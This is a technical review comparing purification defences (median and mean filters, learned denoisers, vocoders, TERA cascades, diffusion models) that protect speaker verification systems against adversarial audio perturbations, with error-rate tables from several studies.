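Suppose five neighbouring values in a clean recording are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and an attacker raises the middle one to 7. A median filter three values wide takes the windows (4, 4, 7), (4, 7, 5) and (7, 5, 5), whose medians are 4, 5 and 5. If the end values stay as they are, the output is 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, which matches the clean recording. A mean filter of the same width gives 4, 5, 5.3, 5.7, 5, which lowers the spike but spreads it over its neighbours.

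If nobody had attacked the recording and the 7 were a real peak in the speaker's voice, the median filter would still output 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and remove the peak. Real perturbations are also harder to remove than this one, because methods such as FGSM change nearly every value, leaving few unchanged neighbours for the filter to use.

Wu and colleagues tested all three filters in 2021 as baselines for their self-supervised filter. They used the feature-level BIM attack described earlier, and the attacker did not know about the filter.

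| Verifier and filter | False acceptances under attack | False rejections under attack | EER on clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector, none | 72.30% | 64.29% | 8.87% |
| r-vector, mean | 29.74% | 29.00% | 27.59% |
| r-vector, median | 30.67% | 29.65% | 27.30% |
| r-vector, Gaussian | 32.16% | 32.68% | 30.80% |
| x-vector, none | 67.29% | 82.25% | 6.59% |
| x-vector, mean | 28.07% | 27.71% | 25.80% |
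| x-vector, median | 28.81% | 27.49% | 23.69% |
| x-vector, Gaussian | 30.48% | 28.79% | 28.20% |

With the mean filter, the r-vector system accepted 29.74% of attacking impostors, but its error rate on clean speech was already 27.59%. The perturbation accounted for only about two points, and the filter caused almost all the remaining errors.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the filters can't rebuild clean speech perfectly and so add noise. Smoothing works best when the wanted signal varies slowly and the unwanted one varies quickly, but verifiers rely on fine spectral detail to tell voices apart. Averaging neighbouring values blurs that detail and makes different speakers look more alike. The verifier was also trained on unsmoothed speech, so even the details that survive differ in form from those in its training data.

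The mean filter is worth having only where attacks are common. Let $r$ be the number of clean target trials for every attacked one. The r-vector system makes equally many false rejections with and without the mean filter when

$$64.29 + 8.87\,r = 29.00 + 27.59\,r,$$

which gives $r \approx 1.9$. Wu and colleagues found the same crossover in their mixed trials: once clean recordings outnumbered attacked ones by about two to one, the verifier rejected fewer rightful users without a smoothing filter. A bank with one attack in every hundred calls would be far past that point.

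Smoothing the waveform has similar problems. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked an ECAPA-TDNN verifier with MI-FGSM on LibriSpeech recordings. The attack pushed each embedding away from the speaker's own, which would help someone hide their identity. A median filter three samples wide reduced the EER from 56.74% to 38.66% for male speakers and from 53.72% to 37.26% for female speakers. But it also raised the mean squared difference between the attacked and original waveforms from 22.67 to 1,388.98, so by this measure the filter distorted the speech about 60 times as much as the attack had.

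### Filters that learn from attacked speech

A smoothing filter treats every rapid change alike. If developers have a clean recording $x$ and an attacked version $\tilde{x}$ of it, they can instead train a network $h$ to estimate the perturbation and then subtract the estimate:

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} - h(\tilde{x}).$$

Training on many such pairs brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$. In principle, the network can keep a real peak in the voice and remove an artificial one of the same height, because it uses the surrounding speech to distinguish them.

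Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to speaker recognition in *Adversarial Separation Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020). Their AS-Net is a separate network that separates the perturbation from the speech in every recording before the recogniser processes it. They gave AS-Net a compression structure and added a "speaker quality" term to the loss, presumably to stop it from removing speaker information along with the perturbation. On VCTK, a collection of English sentences read by speakers with various accents, AS-Net significantly outperformed adversarial training. It also outperformed feature squeezing, which reduces the precision of the input, and APE-GAN, another network trained to remove perturbations.

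Wu and colleagues objected that such a filter is specific to the attacks in its training data and even overfits them. They inferred this from how developers train the network and did not test it. In their 2023 overview, they made the milder point that the method requires prior knowledge of how attackers generate their samples.

Chen and colleagues' experiments give the objection some support. They trained one version of FRCRN, a network that removes background noise from speech, on ordinary recorded noise and another on pairs of clean and attacked speech. They also trained a second noise-removal network, DCCRN, on such pairs. The attacked speech came from three attacks. MI-FGSM and its variant GRA are gradient attacks, while SSED is a trained network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. The table gives the EER for male speakers, which was 1.21% on clean speech.

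| Filter | MI-FGSM | GRA | SSED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.74% | 32.09% | 18.62% |
| FRCRN, trained on ordinary noise | 56.63% | – | 18.07% |
| FRCRN, trained on the attack | 30.67% | 13.58% | 1.31% |
| DCCRN, trained on the attack | 32.42% | 10.73% | 1.31% |

The version trained on ordinary noise had almost no effect, although its training noise was about as faint as the perturbations. Training a network to remove hum and chatter evidently doesn't teach it to remove a computed perturbation.

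Training FRCRN on the attack it had to remove brought the EER almost back to its clean value against SSED, but against MI-FGSM nearly a third of decisions were still wrong. The remaining perturbation was enough to mislead the verifier, even though FRCRN had removed more than half of the squared error that MI-FGSM introduced. The filter probably did better against SSED because SSED applies the same fixed function to every recording, which another network can learn to reverse. MI-FGSM is a gradient attack and computes a new perturbation for each recording.

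MI-FGSM perturbations were easier to counter when the attacker had computed them on a different verifier from the one being tested. In that case, the FRCRN trained on the attack reduced the EER for male speakers from 18.01% to 5.50%.

These conditions favour a learned filter, since Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each attack and tested it on that attack. They did not test a filter on an unfamiliar attack, so overfitting in the strict sense remains an inference. The results do show that the filter needs suitable attacks in its training data, and that even these may not be enough. Chen and colleagues removed perturbations almost completely only when they trained the attack generator and the filter together. Joint training could suit a privacy tool that disguises a voice and later restores it, but an attacker would not cooperate with a bank in this way.

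### Filters that rebuild speech from a model of clean speech

Without needing attacked examples, Joshi and colleagues trained three generative models (models that produce new data resembling their training data) on ordinary speech and used them to rebuild each input. The idea is that clean speech occupies a small region of all possible inputs and a perturbation pushes a recording just outside it. Replacing the recording with a nearby one that the model can produce should return it to that region.

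**DefenseGAN** comes from image recognition. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that developers train against each other. A generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into artificial data, and a second network learns to tell the result from real data. In the version by Joshi and colleagues, the generator produced blocks of filterbank features 80 windows long, or about 0.8 seconds of speech at the usual spacing. To filter a block $x$, DefenseGAN searches for the vector whose output comes closest to it,

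$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and uses $G(z^*)$ instead. The search takes many gradient steps from several random starting points, and the filter has to repeat it for every block, so it is very slow.

The rebuilt features were too smooth and harmed recognition of clean speech, so Joshi and colleagues mixed them in equal parts with the original features. A mixture with one quarter rebuilt features gave no protection, and one with three quarters reduced clean accuracy to 72%. The equal mixture kept clean accuracy high, but it also kept half of every change the attacker made.

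**The variational autoencoder** (VAE) has an encoder that turns the features into a random code $z$ and a decoder that rebuilds the features from this code. Developers train both to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log P(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,P(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes whose distribution $q(z|x)$ differs from a standard distribution, $P(z)$, which limits how much information about the input a code can carry. Joshi and colleagues expected the main features of speech to pass through this bottleneck and small perturbations to be lost. They also gave the encoder noisy, reverberant speech during training and had the decoder predict the clean original. Filtering takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder.

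**The vocoder** is a network that generates a waveform from a compact description of speech. Parallel WaveGAN, the vocoder used here, takes the input's filterbank features and random noise and generates a new recording in one pass. The verifier then computes its features from this recording. The vocoder discards whatever its input features don't describe, including part of the perturbation, but a perturbation that alters those features can still pass into the new recording.

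### The comparison on one network

Joshi and colleagues tested these filters on the same 40-speaker identification task as their adversarially trained networks. They also tested randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, without any averaging. The network is trained on noisy speech beforehand so that it can cope with the added noise.

Every attacker in this comparison knew about the filter, but some knew more than others. In an exact attack, the attacker has the filter's weights and can use its true gradients. In an approximated attack, the attacker runs the recording through the real filter but substitutes a simpler function to compute the gradient. Attackers could use only approximated attacks against DefenseGAN, because its search has no gradient they could follow directly.

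The table shows the share of recordings whose speaker the network identified correctly. The number after each attack's name is the perturbation bound as a share of full scale.

| Defence | Clean | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | BIM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 1.4% |
| PGD training, random bound | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% | 8.9% | 25.0% | 30.3% |
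| Added noise | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% | 64.4% | 96.9% |
| DefenseGAN, approximated | 96.3% | 23.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| VAE, approximated | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 56.1% |
| VAE, exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder, approximated | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder, exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 83.0% | 37.5% |
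| Noise, then VAE, exact | 95.2% | 95.8% | 94.2% | 19.1% | 65.6% | 95.8% |
| Noise, then vocoder, approximated | 95.6% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Noise, then vocoder, exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

The vocoder looked almost perfect against attacks that used approximated gradients because those attacks missed perturbations that would have worked. Accuracy stayed at 97.2% under a BIM perturbation with a bound of 0.1, which is plainly audible. With exact gradients, a perturbation a tenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

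The VAE protected less than the vocoder against approximated attacks and about equally little against exact attacks at small bounds. It also reduced clean accuracy to about 91%, which Joshi and colleagues raised to about 99% by retraining the recogniser on the VAE's output. This suggests that much of the harm a filter does comes from giving the recogniser input unlike its training data, although an operator who can't retrain the verifier can't use this fix. DefenseGAN gave useful protection only against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

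Added noise accounts for most of the resistance to exact attacks. Noise alone kept accuracy at 97.7% against BIM at a bound of 0.01, while the best adversarially trained network in these tests reached 39.4%. Putting the vocoder after the noise reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 86.7%. Against single-step FGSM at a bound of 0.1, however, the vocoder raised accuracy from 64.4% with noise alone to 88.9%. No combination withstood an exact BIM attack at that bound.

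Joshi and colleagues recommended noise followed by the vocoder, which averaged 93% across the approximated attacks, compared with 52% for the undefended network. Averaging the same results for the vocoder alone gives about 96%. Under exact attacks, the combination averages about 76%, the same as noise alone. The combination is therefore a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know whether attackers will obtain the filter, but it isn't clearly the strongest defence against either kind of attack.

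The BIM results above come from short attacks, and the combination also did worse against longer ones. When Joshi and colleagues used 50 or 100 steps with approximated gradients, accuracy stayed above 99% with the vocoder alone but fell to between 70% and 78% with the combination.

### The same filters on a verifier

High accuracy among 40 known speakers was a poor predictor of verification performance. Joshi and colleagues tested the vocoder again on about 37,000 VoxCeleb1 trials. They gave the attacker exact gradients and cut test recordings to five seconds so that the attack would fit in memory. The table gives the verifier's EER.

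| Defence | Clean | FGSM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.0001 | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 37.96% | 48.89% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Vocoder | 3.08% | 31.46% | 23.98% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 41.97% |
| Noise, then vocoder | 21.29% | 23.08% | 22.28% | 27.89% | 49.48% | 21.23% |

The vocoder alone raised the EER on clean speech by less than one percentage point. It halved the EER under the weakest BIM attack but made no difference at a bound of 0.001, about the strength of Bai and colleagues' attacks.

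Adding noise held the EER under that stronger attack to 27.89%, but it raised the clean EER nearly tenfold, to 21.29%. As with the mean filter, the verifier makes almost as many mistakes without an attack as with one, because the defence itself causes most of them. In the identification test, clean accuracy was still 97.1% with noise of the same strength added before the vocoder. Lost detail harms verification more because it uses a fixed threshold.

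### Gains over smoothing and the role of training data

Against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, rebuilding speech with a vocoder works much better than smoothing it. In the MI-FGSM experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder reduced the EER for male speakers from 56.74% to 13.69%, while the median filter reduced it only to 38.66%. The advantage disappeared on a second verifier that the attacker had not used to compute the perturbations, where the EER was 13.93% with the vocoder and 13.36% with the median filter.

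The vocoder's output also sounded worse. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a maximum of 4.5, the attacked recordings scored 3.64 and the rebuilt ones 2.20. A speech recogniser got 4.82% of words wrong in the attacked recordings and 8.75% in the rebuilt ones. An operator can avoid this by sending the rebuilt audio only to the verifier and keeping the original for human listeners and other software.

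Training a vocoder requires no examples of attacks, but it does require varied speech. Joshi and colleagues compared their VoxCeleb2 vocoder with a public one trained on Arctic, which has far fewer voices. Clean accuracy was 99.5% with the VoxCeleb2 vocoder and 96.4% with the Arctic one. Under FGSM at a bound of 0.1, accuracy fell to 86.6% and 33.9%, respectively. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of speakers and recording conditions in VoxCeleb2. DefenseGAN gave little protection because its generator never learned to produce sufficiently detailed speech.

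Filters trained on attacks can do even better when the training data match the attack they face. Against SSED, Chen and colleagues' vocoder reduced the EER for male speakers from 18.62% to 8.65%, while the noise-removal networks trained on that attack reduced it to 1.31%. An operator can expect the 1.31% figure only if the attacker uses the same generator.

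## Can a self-supervised filter clean speech features without having seen an attack?

A filter that learns from attacked speech depends on having the right attacks in its training data. A self-supervised filter avoids this by learning from ordinary recordings alone. Developers corrupt parts of a recording and train a network to restore them, using the original as the target, so nobody has to label speakers or generate attacks. *Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Cascaded Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to put such a network in front of a verifier. The network did less harm to clean speech than smoothing did, but it performed badly in a later test on a more accurate verifier.

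### Learning to restore corrupted speech

The network was TERA (Transformer Encoder Representations from Alteration), which Liu, Li and Lee introduced in *TERA* (2020). A transformer is a network in which the output for each window of speech can draw on every other window in the recording. Liu and colleagues originally used TERA's internal values as input for tasks such as speech recognition, so after training they discarded the last part of the network, which rebuilds the features. The filter keeps that part. It takes in the recording's features and outputs rebuilt ones, from which the verifier computes its embedding.

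The features here were 24 MFCCs per window, so three seconds of speech form a grid of about 7,200 values. In their longer study of the same year, Wu and colleagues corrupted this grid in three ways and trained seven filters, one for each corruption alone and each combination of them.

- Time masking hides blocks of seven consecutive windows, roughly the length of one speech sound, up to a total of 15% of the recording. In a three-second recording that makes six blocks. Usually the hidden values become zero. One time in ten, windows from elsewhere in the recording replace them, and one time in ten they stay as they were.
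- Channel masking, or frequency masking, sets up to five neighbouring coefficients to zero for the whole length of the recording. One time in six it hides nothing.
- Magnitude alteration adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2 to the whole grid, with a probability of 15%.

The cases without any masking prepare the network for real use, when it receives complete recordings.

Training minimises the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the original features $X$ and the network's output for the corrupted version $\tilde{X}$:

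$$L = \sum_{t,c} \big|X_{t,c} - R(\tilde{X})_{t,c}\big|.$$

Here $R$ is the network, $t$ indexes the windows and $c$ the coefficients. If three original values are 4, 5 and 5 and the network outputs 4.2, 4.6 and 5.1, the three errors add 0.7 to the loss. The sum covers the whole grid, so the network has to reproduce the intact values as well as fill the gaps. The network was trained on the 2,442 hours of speech in VoxCeleb2.

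The network can restore a hidden value only from its surroundings, so it has to learn which patterns occur together in speech. A perturbation doesn't follow those patterns, so Wu and colleagues expected the network to treat it as superficial noise and output something more consistent with the surrounding speech. In their 2023 overview, they grouped the method with the variational autoencoder and DefenseGAN, which also bring an input closer to ordinary speech.

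But the loss has no term that penalises perturbations. A network could copy intact values exactly and still score well, but it would then copy an attacker's changes too. Liu and colleagues noticed a related weakness in some models trained only with time masking, which didn't improve with more training data. They attributed this to the models memorising every detail, including unnecessary noise.

Magnitude alteration is the corruption most like an attack. Its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the BIM attack on the r-vector system could change each value by at most 0.3. If the two figures are on the same scale, the network trained on noise at least as strong as the perturbation, although the noise, unlike the perturbation, was random.

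### Several copies in series

One pass through TERA removes only part of a perturbation, so Wu and colleagues ran the features through several identical copies of the network in sequence and gave the verifier only the last output. The copies need no further training, and an operator can store one set of weights and run it repeatedly.

Each pass also removes some of the speaker's voice. Suppose a pass removed a fifth of the perturbation and 3% of the detail that distinguishes one speaker from another. After nine passes, 13% of the perturbation and 76% of the detail would remain. A real network won't remove the same share each time, but cascading still helps only if the network removes the perturbation much faster than it removes the speaker's detail. If the network rebuilt clean speech perfectly, an operator could add as many copies of it as computing time allowed.

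In the first experiment, Wu and colleagues trained TERA with time and channel masking but no added noise, and tested it on the r-vector system. Ten copies of TERA reduced the EER under the BIM attack from 66.02% to 22.94%, but nearly doubled the EER on unattacked speech, from 8.87% to 17.32%.

### Nine copies on two verifiers

The longer study added a third corruption, magnitude alteration, and the filter trained with all three did best. Wu and colleagues chose nine copies to balance cleaning attacked speech against preserving clean speech. The attacker knew the verifier but not the filter.

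| Verifier and filter | False acceptances under attack | False rejections under attack | EER on clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector, none | 72.30% | 64.29% | 8.87% |
| r-vector, nine copies | 20.82% | 22.72% | 14.59% |
| x-vector, none | 67.29% | 82.25% | 6.59% |
| x-vector, nine copies | 26.21% | 27.06% | 11.29% |

The r-vector system's clean EER was nearly three percentage points lower than with the ten copies in the first experiment. The added noise may have helped, but one fewer pass would also do less damage.

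The nine copies improved on smoothing mainly on clean speech. On the x-vector system, using the mean filter instead of the nine copies raised the false acceptance rate under attack by less than two percentage points but more than doubled the clean EER. On the r-vector system, the nine copies did clearly better on both measures.

The nine copies removed less of the attack's effect than the mean filter did. On the r-vector system, the false acceptance rate under attack was six percentage points above the clean EER with the nine copies and about two points above it with the mean filter. On the x-vector system, the gap with the nine copies was 15 points, perhaps because the perturbation was twice as large.

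Because the filter harmed clean speech less than smoothing did, it lowered false rejections with up to about eight clean recordings for every attacked one, compared with two for smoothing. Even at eight to one, attacks are far more common than a bank would expect.

### Masking along time and along frequency

Filters that learned from channel masking without time masking behaved quite differently, as these results from Wu and colleagues show for the r-vector system.

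| Corruptions in training | Copies | False acceptances under attack | False rejections under attack | EER on clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 1 | 22.86% | 25.97% | 22.59% |
| Channel | 2 | 29.74% | 32.90% | 29.50% |
| Channel and noise | 1 | 23.23% | 24.68% | 22.59% |
| Channel and noise | 2 | 26.58% | 29.00% | 27.30% |
| Time, channel and noise | 9 | 20.82% | 22.72% | 14.59% |

A single copy of the channel-masking filter raised the clean EER to 22.59%, well above the EER with nine copies of the full filter. Adding a second copy made all the results worse, including the errors under attack. The first copy had already removed almost all of the attack's effect, so the second could only add distortion.

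Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to context. With channel masking alone, the network reconstructs speech poorly and distorts it heavily. When time masking is added, the network learns to use the speech before and after a gap, so it reconstructs speech more accurately.

The choice of features may have contributed. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, TERA worked on 80 frequency bands, and neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together. MFCCs are a transformed version of such bands, and the transform removes most of this correlation, so a block of hidden coefficients is hard to infer from the others. Neighbouring windows don't help, because the same coefficients are missing from every window. Time masking, by contrast, leaves all 24 coefficients visible on both sides of the gap.

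On the x-vector system, one copy of the channel-masking filter produced the lowest false acceptance rate in the study, 7.43%. At the same threshold, the verifier rejected 61.90% of legitimate users whose recordings had been perturbed. Attacked recordings evidently scored low whoever was speaking, which keeps impostors out but doesn't help the verifier tell speakers apart.

Liu and colleagues found that TERA models pretrained with frequency masking alone recognised speakers well, and slightly better than models pretrained with time masking alone. But they tested this by training a classifier on TERA's internal representations, which can contain plenty of information about the speaker even if the reconstructed features are inaccurate. A filter has to output features that an existing verifier can use, so a pretrained model's good results on speaker recognition are weak evidence that it will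 make a good filter.

With time masking alone, TERA is the same as an earlier model, Mockingjay. Before the work on verifiers, Wu and others had put Mockingjay in front of a spoofing detector to protect it from black-box attacks. They had to modify and retrain the detector, whereas the TERA cascade works with an unchanged verifier.

### Training the verifier on filtered speech

An operator who can change the verifier can recover some of the lost accuracy. Wu and colleagues passed the VoxCeleb1 training speech through the nine copies and combined the result with the original speech. They then trained the r-vector system on this mixture for three more passes and the x-vector system for six more.

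The clean EER fell from 14.59% to 11.99% for the r-vector system and from 11.29% to 8.29% for the x-vector system. The r-vector system regained a little under half of the accuracy it had lost to the filter, and the x-vector system regained nearly two thirds. Wu and colleagues say that the filter remained as effective against attacks as before, but they give no error rates for this.

Part of the harm therefore came from the mismatch with the verifier's training data, as with Joshi and colleagues' autoencoder. The remaining loss, 3.12 points for the r-vector system, may have occurred because the filter destroyed speaker detail, which further training of the verifier cannot restore.

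Like adversarial training, fine-tuning requires access to the verifier's weights and new embeddings for enrolled speakers. But it takes much less computation, because it needs only a few passes through the data and no perturbed examples.

### Other attacks and the size of the test

Wu and colleagues also tested the filter against FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA finds the value in the feature grid that most influences the score, changes it, and repeats the search up to 300 times. In a three-second recording it can therefore alter at most about 4% of the values, but it may move each by 2.0, nearly seven times the BIM limit. JSMA was the most damaging of the three attacks on the r-vector system, with an EER of 80.52%.

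False acceptances on the r-vector system fell steeply under all three attacks as the number of copies grew, and the three curves had similar shapes. Wu and colleagues used the same filter against all three. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't depend on one attack algorithm, since JSMA makes a few large changes and BIM makes many small ones. But all three attacks altered the features directly, used the verifier's gradients and did not account for the filter.

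The main tests used only 1,000 trials, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the BIM test on all 37,720 trials in the VoxCeleb1 test list. With nine copies, the r-vector system falsely accepted 21.68% of attacking impostors and falsely rejected 19.63% of rightful users, and its clean EER was 13.50%. The x-vector results were also within three points of those on the small sample. However, all the trials come from the same 40 speakers.

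The verifiers are a more serious limit. The filter added 5.72 points to the r-vector system's clean EER, which is several times the total error of any verifier that Bai and colleagues tested in 2026. A more accurate verifier may also depend on finer details of the voice, which a filter is more likely to lose.

Attacks on features may also be easier to clean than attacks on audio. Neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds, so in real audio their features change together. An attacker who edits the features directly can push adjacent windows in opposite directions, and a network that has learned how speech develops over time may be good at removing these changes. Features computed from a perturbed waveform are at least consistent with some real sound.

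Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) turned to attacks on the waveform in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*. They described the self-supervised filters as frequency-domain defences and proposed a vocoder-based detector to complement them.

### A test on a stronger verifier

Two years later, *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) tested TERA under harder conditions. The verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN with a clean EER of 0.83% on 1,000 VoxCeleb1 trials. The attack perturbed the waveform in 50 steps instead of the features in five steps. Bai, Zhang and Li retrained TERA for this verifier's input, which has 80 filterbank values per window, and otherwise kept the original settings. The attacker again knew nothing about the filter. The table gives the EERs.

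| Filter | Clean | PGD, Euclidean norm | BIM, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 91.68% | 92.13% |
| TERA, one copy | 20.89% | 48.36% | 26.50% |
| TERA, nine copies | 35.82% | 42.36% | 39.55% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 10.97% | 26.72% | 13.87% |

One copy of TERA raised the clean EER by 20 points and nine copies raised it by 35, which would make the verifier unusable on ordinary speech. Under the PGD attack, the EER with one copy was close to that of random guessing. Gaussian smoothing, the worst of the smoothing filters in the 2021 experiments, did better in all three columns.

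Additional copies damaged clean speech quickly, as they had with the channel-masking filter. Under BIM, they also raised the EER from 26.50% to 39.55%. Both results suggest that the network didn't reconstruct its input well enough.

The experiment doesn't establish why. The verifier, the features and the attack all differed from those of 2021, and the network had to rebuild more than three times as many values per window. If the mask stayed at five channels, it hid only 6% of the input at a time, compared with 21% of the MFCCs. Liu and colleagues had hidden up to 20% of their 80 bands. Better settings might have produced a better filter, so the test is stronger evidence against this version of TERA than against masked reconstruction in general. It does show that training the same model on new features isn't enough to reproduce the 2021 results with an accurate verifier.

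Bai and colleagues also tried WavLM, a larger self-supervised speech model, and reported an EER of 9.43% on the PGD examples, far better than TERA's 48.36%. But they didn't report its EER on clean speech or describe how they used it as a filter, so we can't tell from the attacked EER alone whether WavLM would suit a working system.

Some later comparisons omit TERA. In 2026, for example, Bai and colleagues compared their own filter with diffusion models, audio codecs and added noise, but not with TERA.

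### Masking with a diffusion model

*MDD*, the 2025 paper on the Mask Diffusion Detector, uses a different form of masked reconstruction. The system is mainly an attack detector, but its output can also go to the verifier as filtered speech. It hides 16-by-16 patches of the spectrogram and adds noise. A diffusion model, which is a network that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data in many small steps, then rebuilds the speech using a transcript from a speech recogniser. A vocoder turns the result into audio.

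Like TERA, the diffusion model learned only from clean speech, 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The test again used an ECAPA-TDNN verifier and a 50-step PGD attack on the waveform, but only impostors' recordings were attacked. The experimenters trained a separate model for each amount of masking.

| Share of spectrogram hidden | EER, clean | EER, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.4% | 73.2% |
| 0% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
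| 10% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 27.6% |
| 75% | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| 100% | 49.4% | 50.0% |

With 10% masking, the clean EER rose by 2.6 points, a small fraction of the increase that TERA had caused in a similar verifier. The EER under attack fell to 18.0%, which is still too high for access control. Heavier masking removed information about the speaker along with the attack. When the system masked everything, the verifier did no better than chance, because a transcript doesn't capture the speaker's voice.

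Masking contributed little to the cleaning. The model without masking still reduced the EER under attack from 73.2% to 19.2%, and 10% masking lowered it by only another 1.2 points. Most of the protection must therefore have come from adding noise, removing it with the diffusion model, and generating new audio. Masking helped more clearly on clean speech, where it lowered the EER from 6.0% to 4.0%.

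## How well do filters that work on the waveform do?

Some filters take in a waveform and output a waveform, whereas TERA and the Mask Diffusion Detector rebuild speech features. An operator can put a waveform filter in front of any verifier, whatever features the verifier computes. The main candidates are diffusion models, audio codecs and plain added noise. In a side-by-side test from July 2026, added noise resisted attacks about as well as a diffusion model did, and a network that learned what noise to add did less harm to clean speech.

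### Adding noise and removing it again

To train a diffusion model, developers first fix a schedule in which step $t$ adds Gaussian noise with a small variance $\beta_t$. Let $a_t$ be the product of the factors $1-\beta$ up to step $t$, and let $e$ be Gaussian noise with one random value per sample. After $t$ steps, a recording $x$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e.$$

The factor $a_t$ starts just below 1 and falls towards 0, so the recording gradually fades into noise.

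The developers then pick a step at random, mix the corresponding amount of noise into a recording, and have the network estimate that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate $\hat e$ and the noise they added. The trained network can then go back one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\hat e(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z.$$

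The bracket subtracts part of the estimated noise, and the last term adds a little fresh noise $z$.

The filter adds only the first few steps' worth of noise to the recording and then removes it. Adding noise for all the steps would leave nothing of the speaker's voice, because the model would then start from pure noise, as it does when generating new audio. Bai, Zhang and Li justify the method with a theorem from image research that clean and attacked data become more alike with every step of noise. With enough noise, the perturbation should no longer matter and the denoiser should return something close to the clean recording, but each step also hides more of the speaker's voice.

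In the schedule Bai and colleagues chose for their 2026 filter, the first variance is 0.0001, so one step multiplies the recording by 0.99995 and adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, or a hundredth of full scale. Two steps bring the standard deviation to about 0.035. Their maximum-norm attacks could change each sample by at most about a thousandth of full scale, so even one step adds noise about ten times that limit.

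### Diffusion filters for speech

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which puts DiffWave, an existing diffusion model for waveforms, in front of a network that recognises spoken commands. The method doesn't require training the diffusion model on attacked speech or retraining the recogniser. Accuracy under attack was up to 20 percentage points higher than with adversarial training. The method already used for images left a lot of noise in the audio, so Wu and colleagues changed how much fresh noise the model adds while denoising. Using an image-type diffusion model on the spectrogram protected the recogniser less well than filtering the waveform.

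Good results on command recognition, which requires only the words, don't show whether AudioPure suits speaker verification, which also requires the details that distinguish one voice from another. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) raises a similar concern that a filter that makes words easier to recognise may remove the faint traces of synthesis that spoofing detectors rely on.

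Bai, Zhang and Li's diffusion-based adversarial purification (DAP), also from 2023, was the first diffusion filter for verifiers. It has DiffWave's architecture but also takes a spectrogram of the recording as input. Its developers trained it on recordings attacked with PGD, so unlike AudioPure, it depends on attack examples.

The two papers that describe DAP differ on how it works. Bai, Zhang and Li write that it adds noise to the recording and then removes it. The 2026 paper, which they wrote with five others, states that DAP skips the noising and applies all the denoising steps directly to the attacked recording. If the later description is right, DAP treats the perturbation itself as the noise to remove. Skipping the noising makes the output sound better, but that step turns out to give most of a diffusion filter's protection.

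Researchers have since modified both designs. *Textual-Driven Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses text extracted from the recording by a large audio language model to guide the denoising, and reports that this made the defence significantly more robust. A two-stage version from the same year saves time by working on a compressed form of the spectrogram, but needs a vocoder to produce audio, which lowers the sound quality. Sample-specific noise injection, a 2025 method, chooses the number of noising steps separately for each recording. Bai and colleagues tried it with AudioPure and found slightly higher error rates than when they used the same number of steps for every recording.

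### Noise without the denoiser

Bai and colleagues tested how much each half of AudioPure contributes. They attacked an ECAPA-TDNN verifier with 50 steps of MI-FGSM, without accounting for the filter, and compared the full filter with its noising step alone. Without a filter, the EER was 1.25% on clean trials and 69.35% under attack.

| Steps of noise | Full AudioPure, clean | Full AudioPure, attacked | Noising only, clean | Noising only, attacked |
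|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% | 4.15% | 4.90% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% | 5.70% | 5.95% |

With one step, the noise alone lowered the EER under attack by 65.3 points, and the denoiser lowered it by another 0.2. In a test with 2,000 target and 2,000 non-target trials, 0.2 points is four trials of each kind, which could easily be chance. With three steps, the verifier made fewer mistakes without the denoiser, on both clean and attacked speech. Scaling the recording down without adding noise left the EER at 69.35%, so the reduction must come from the noise.

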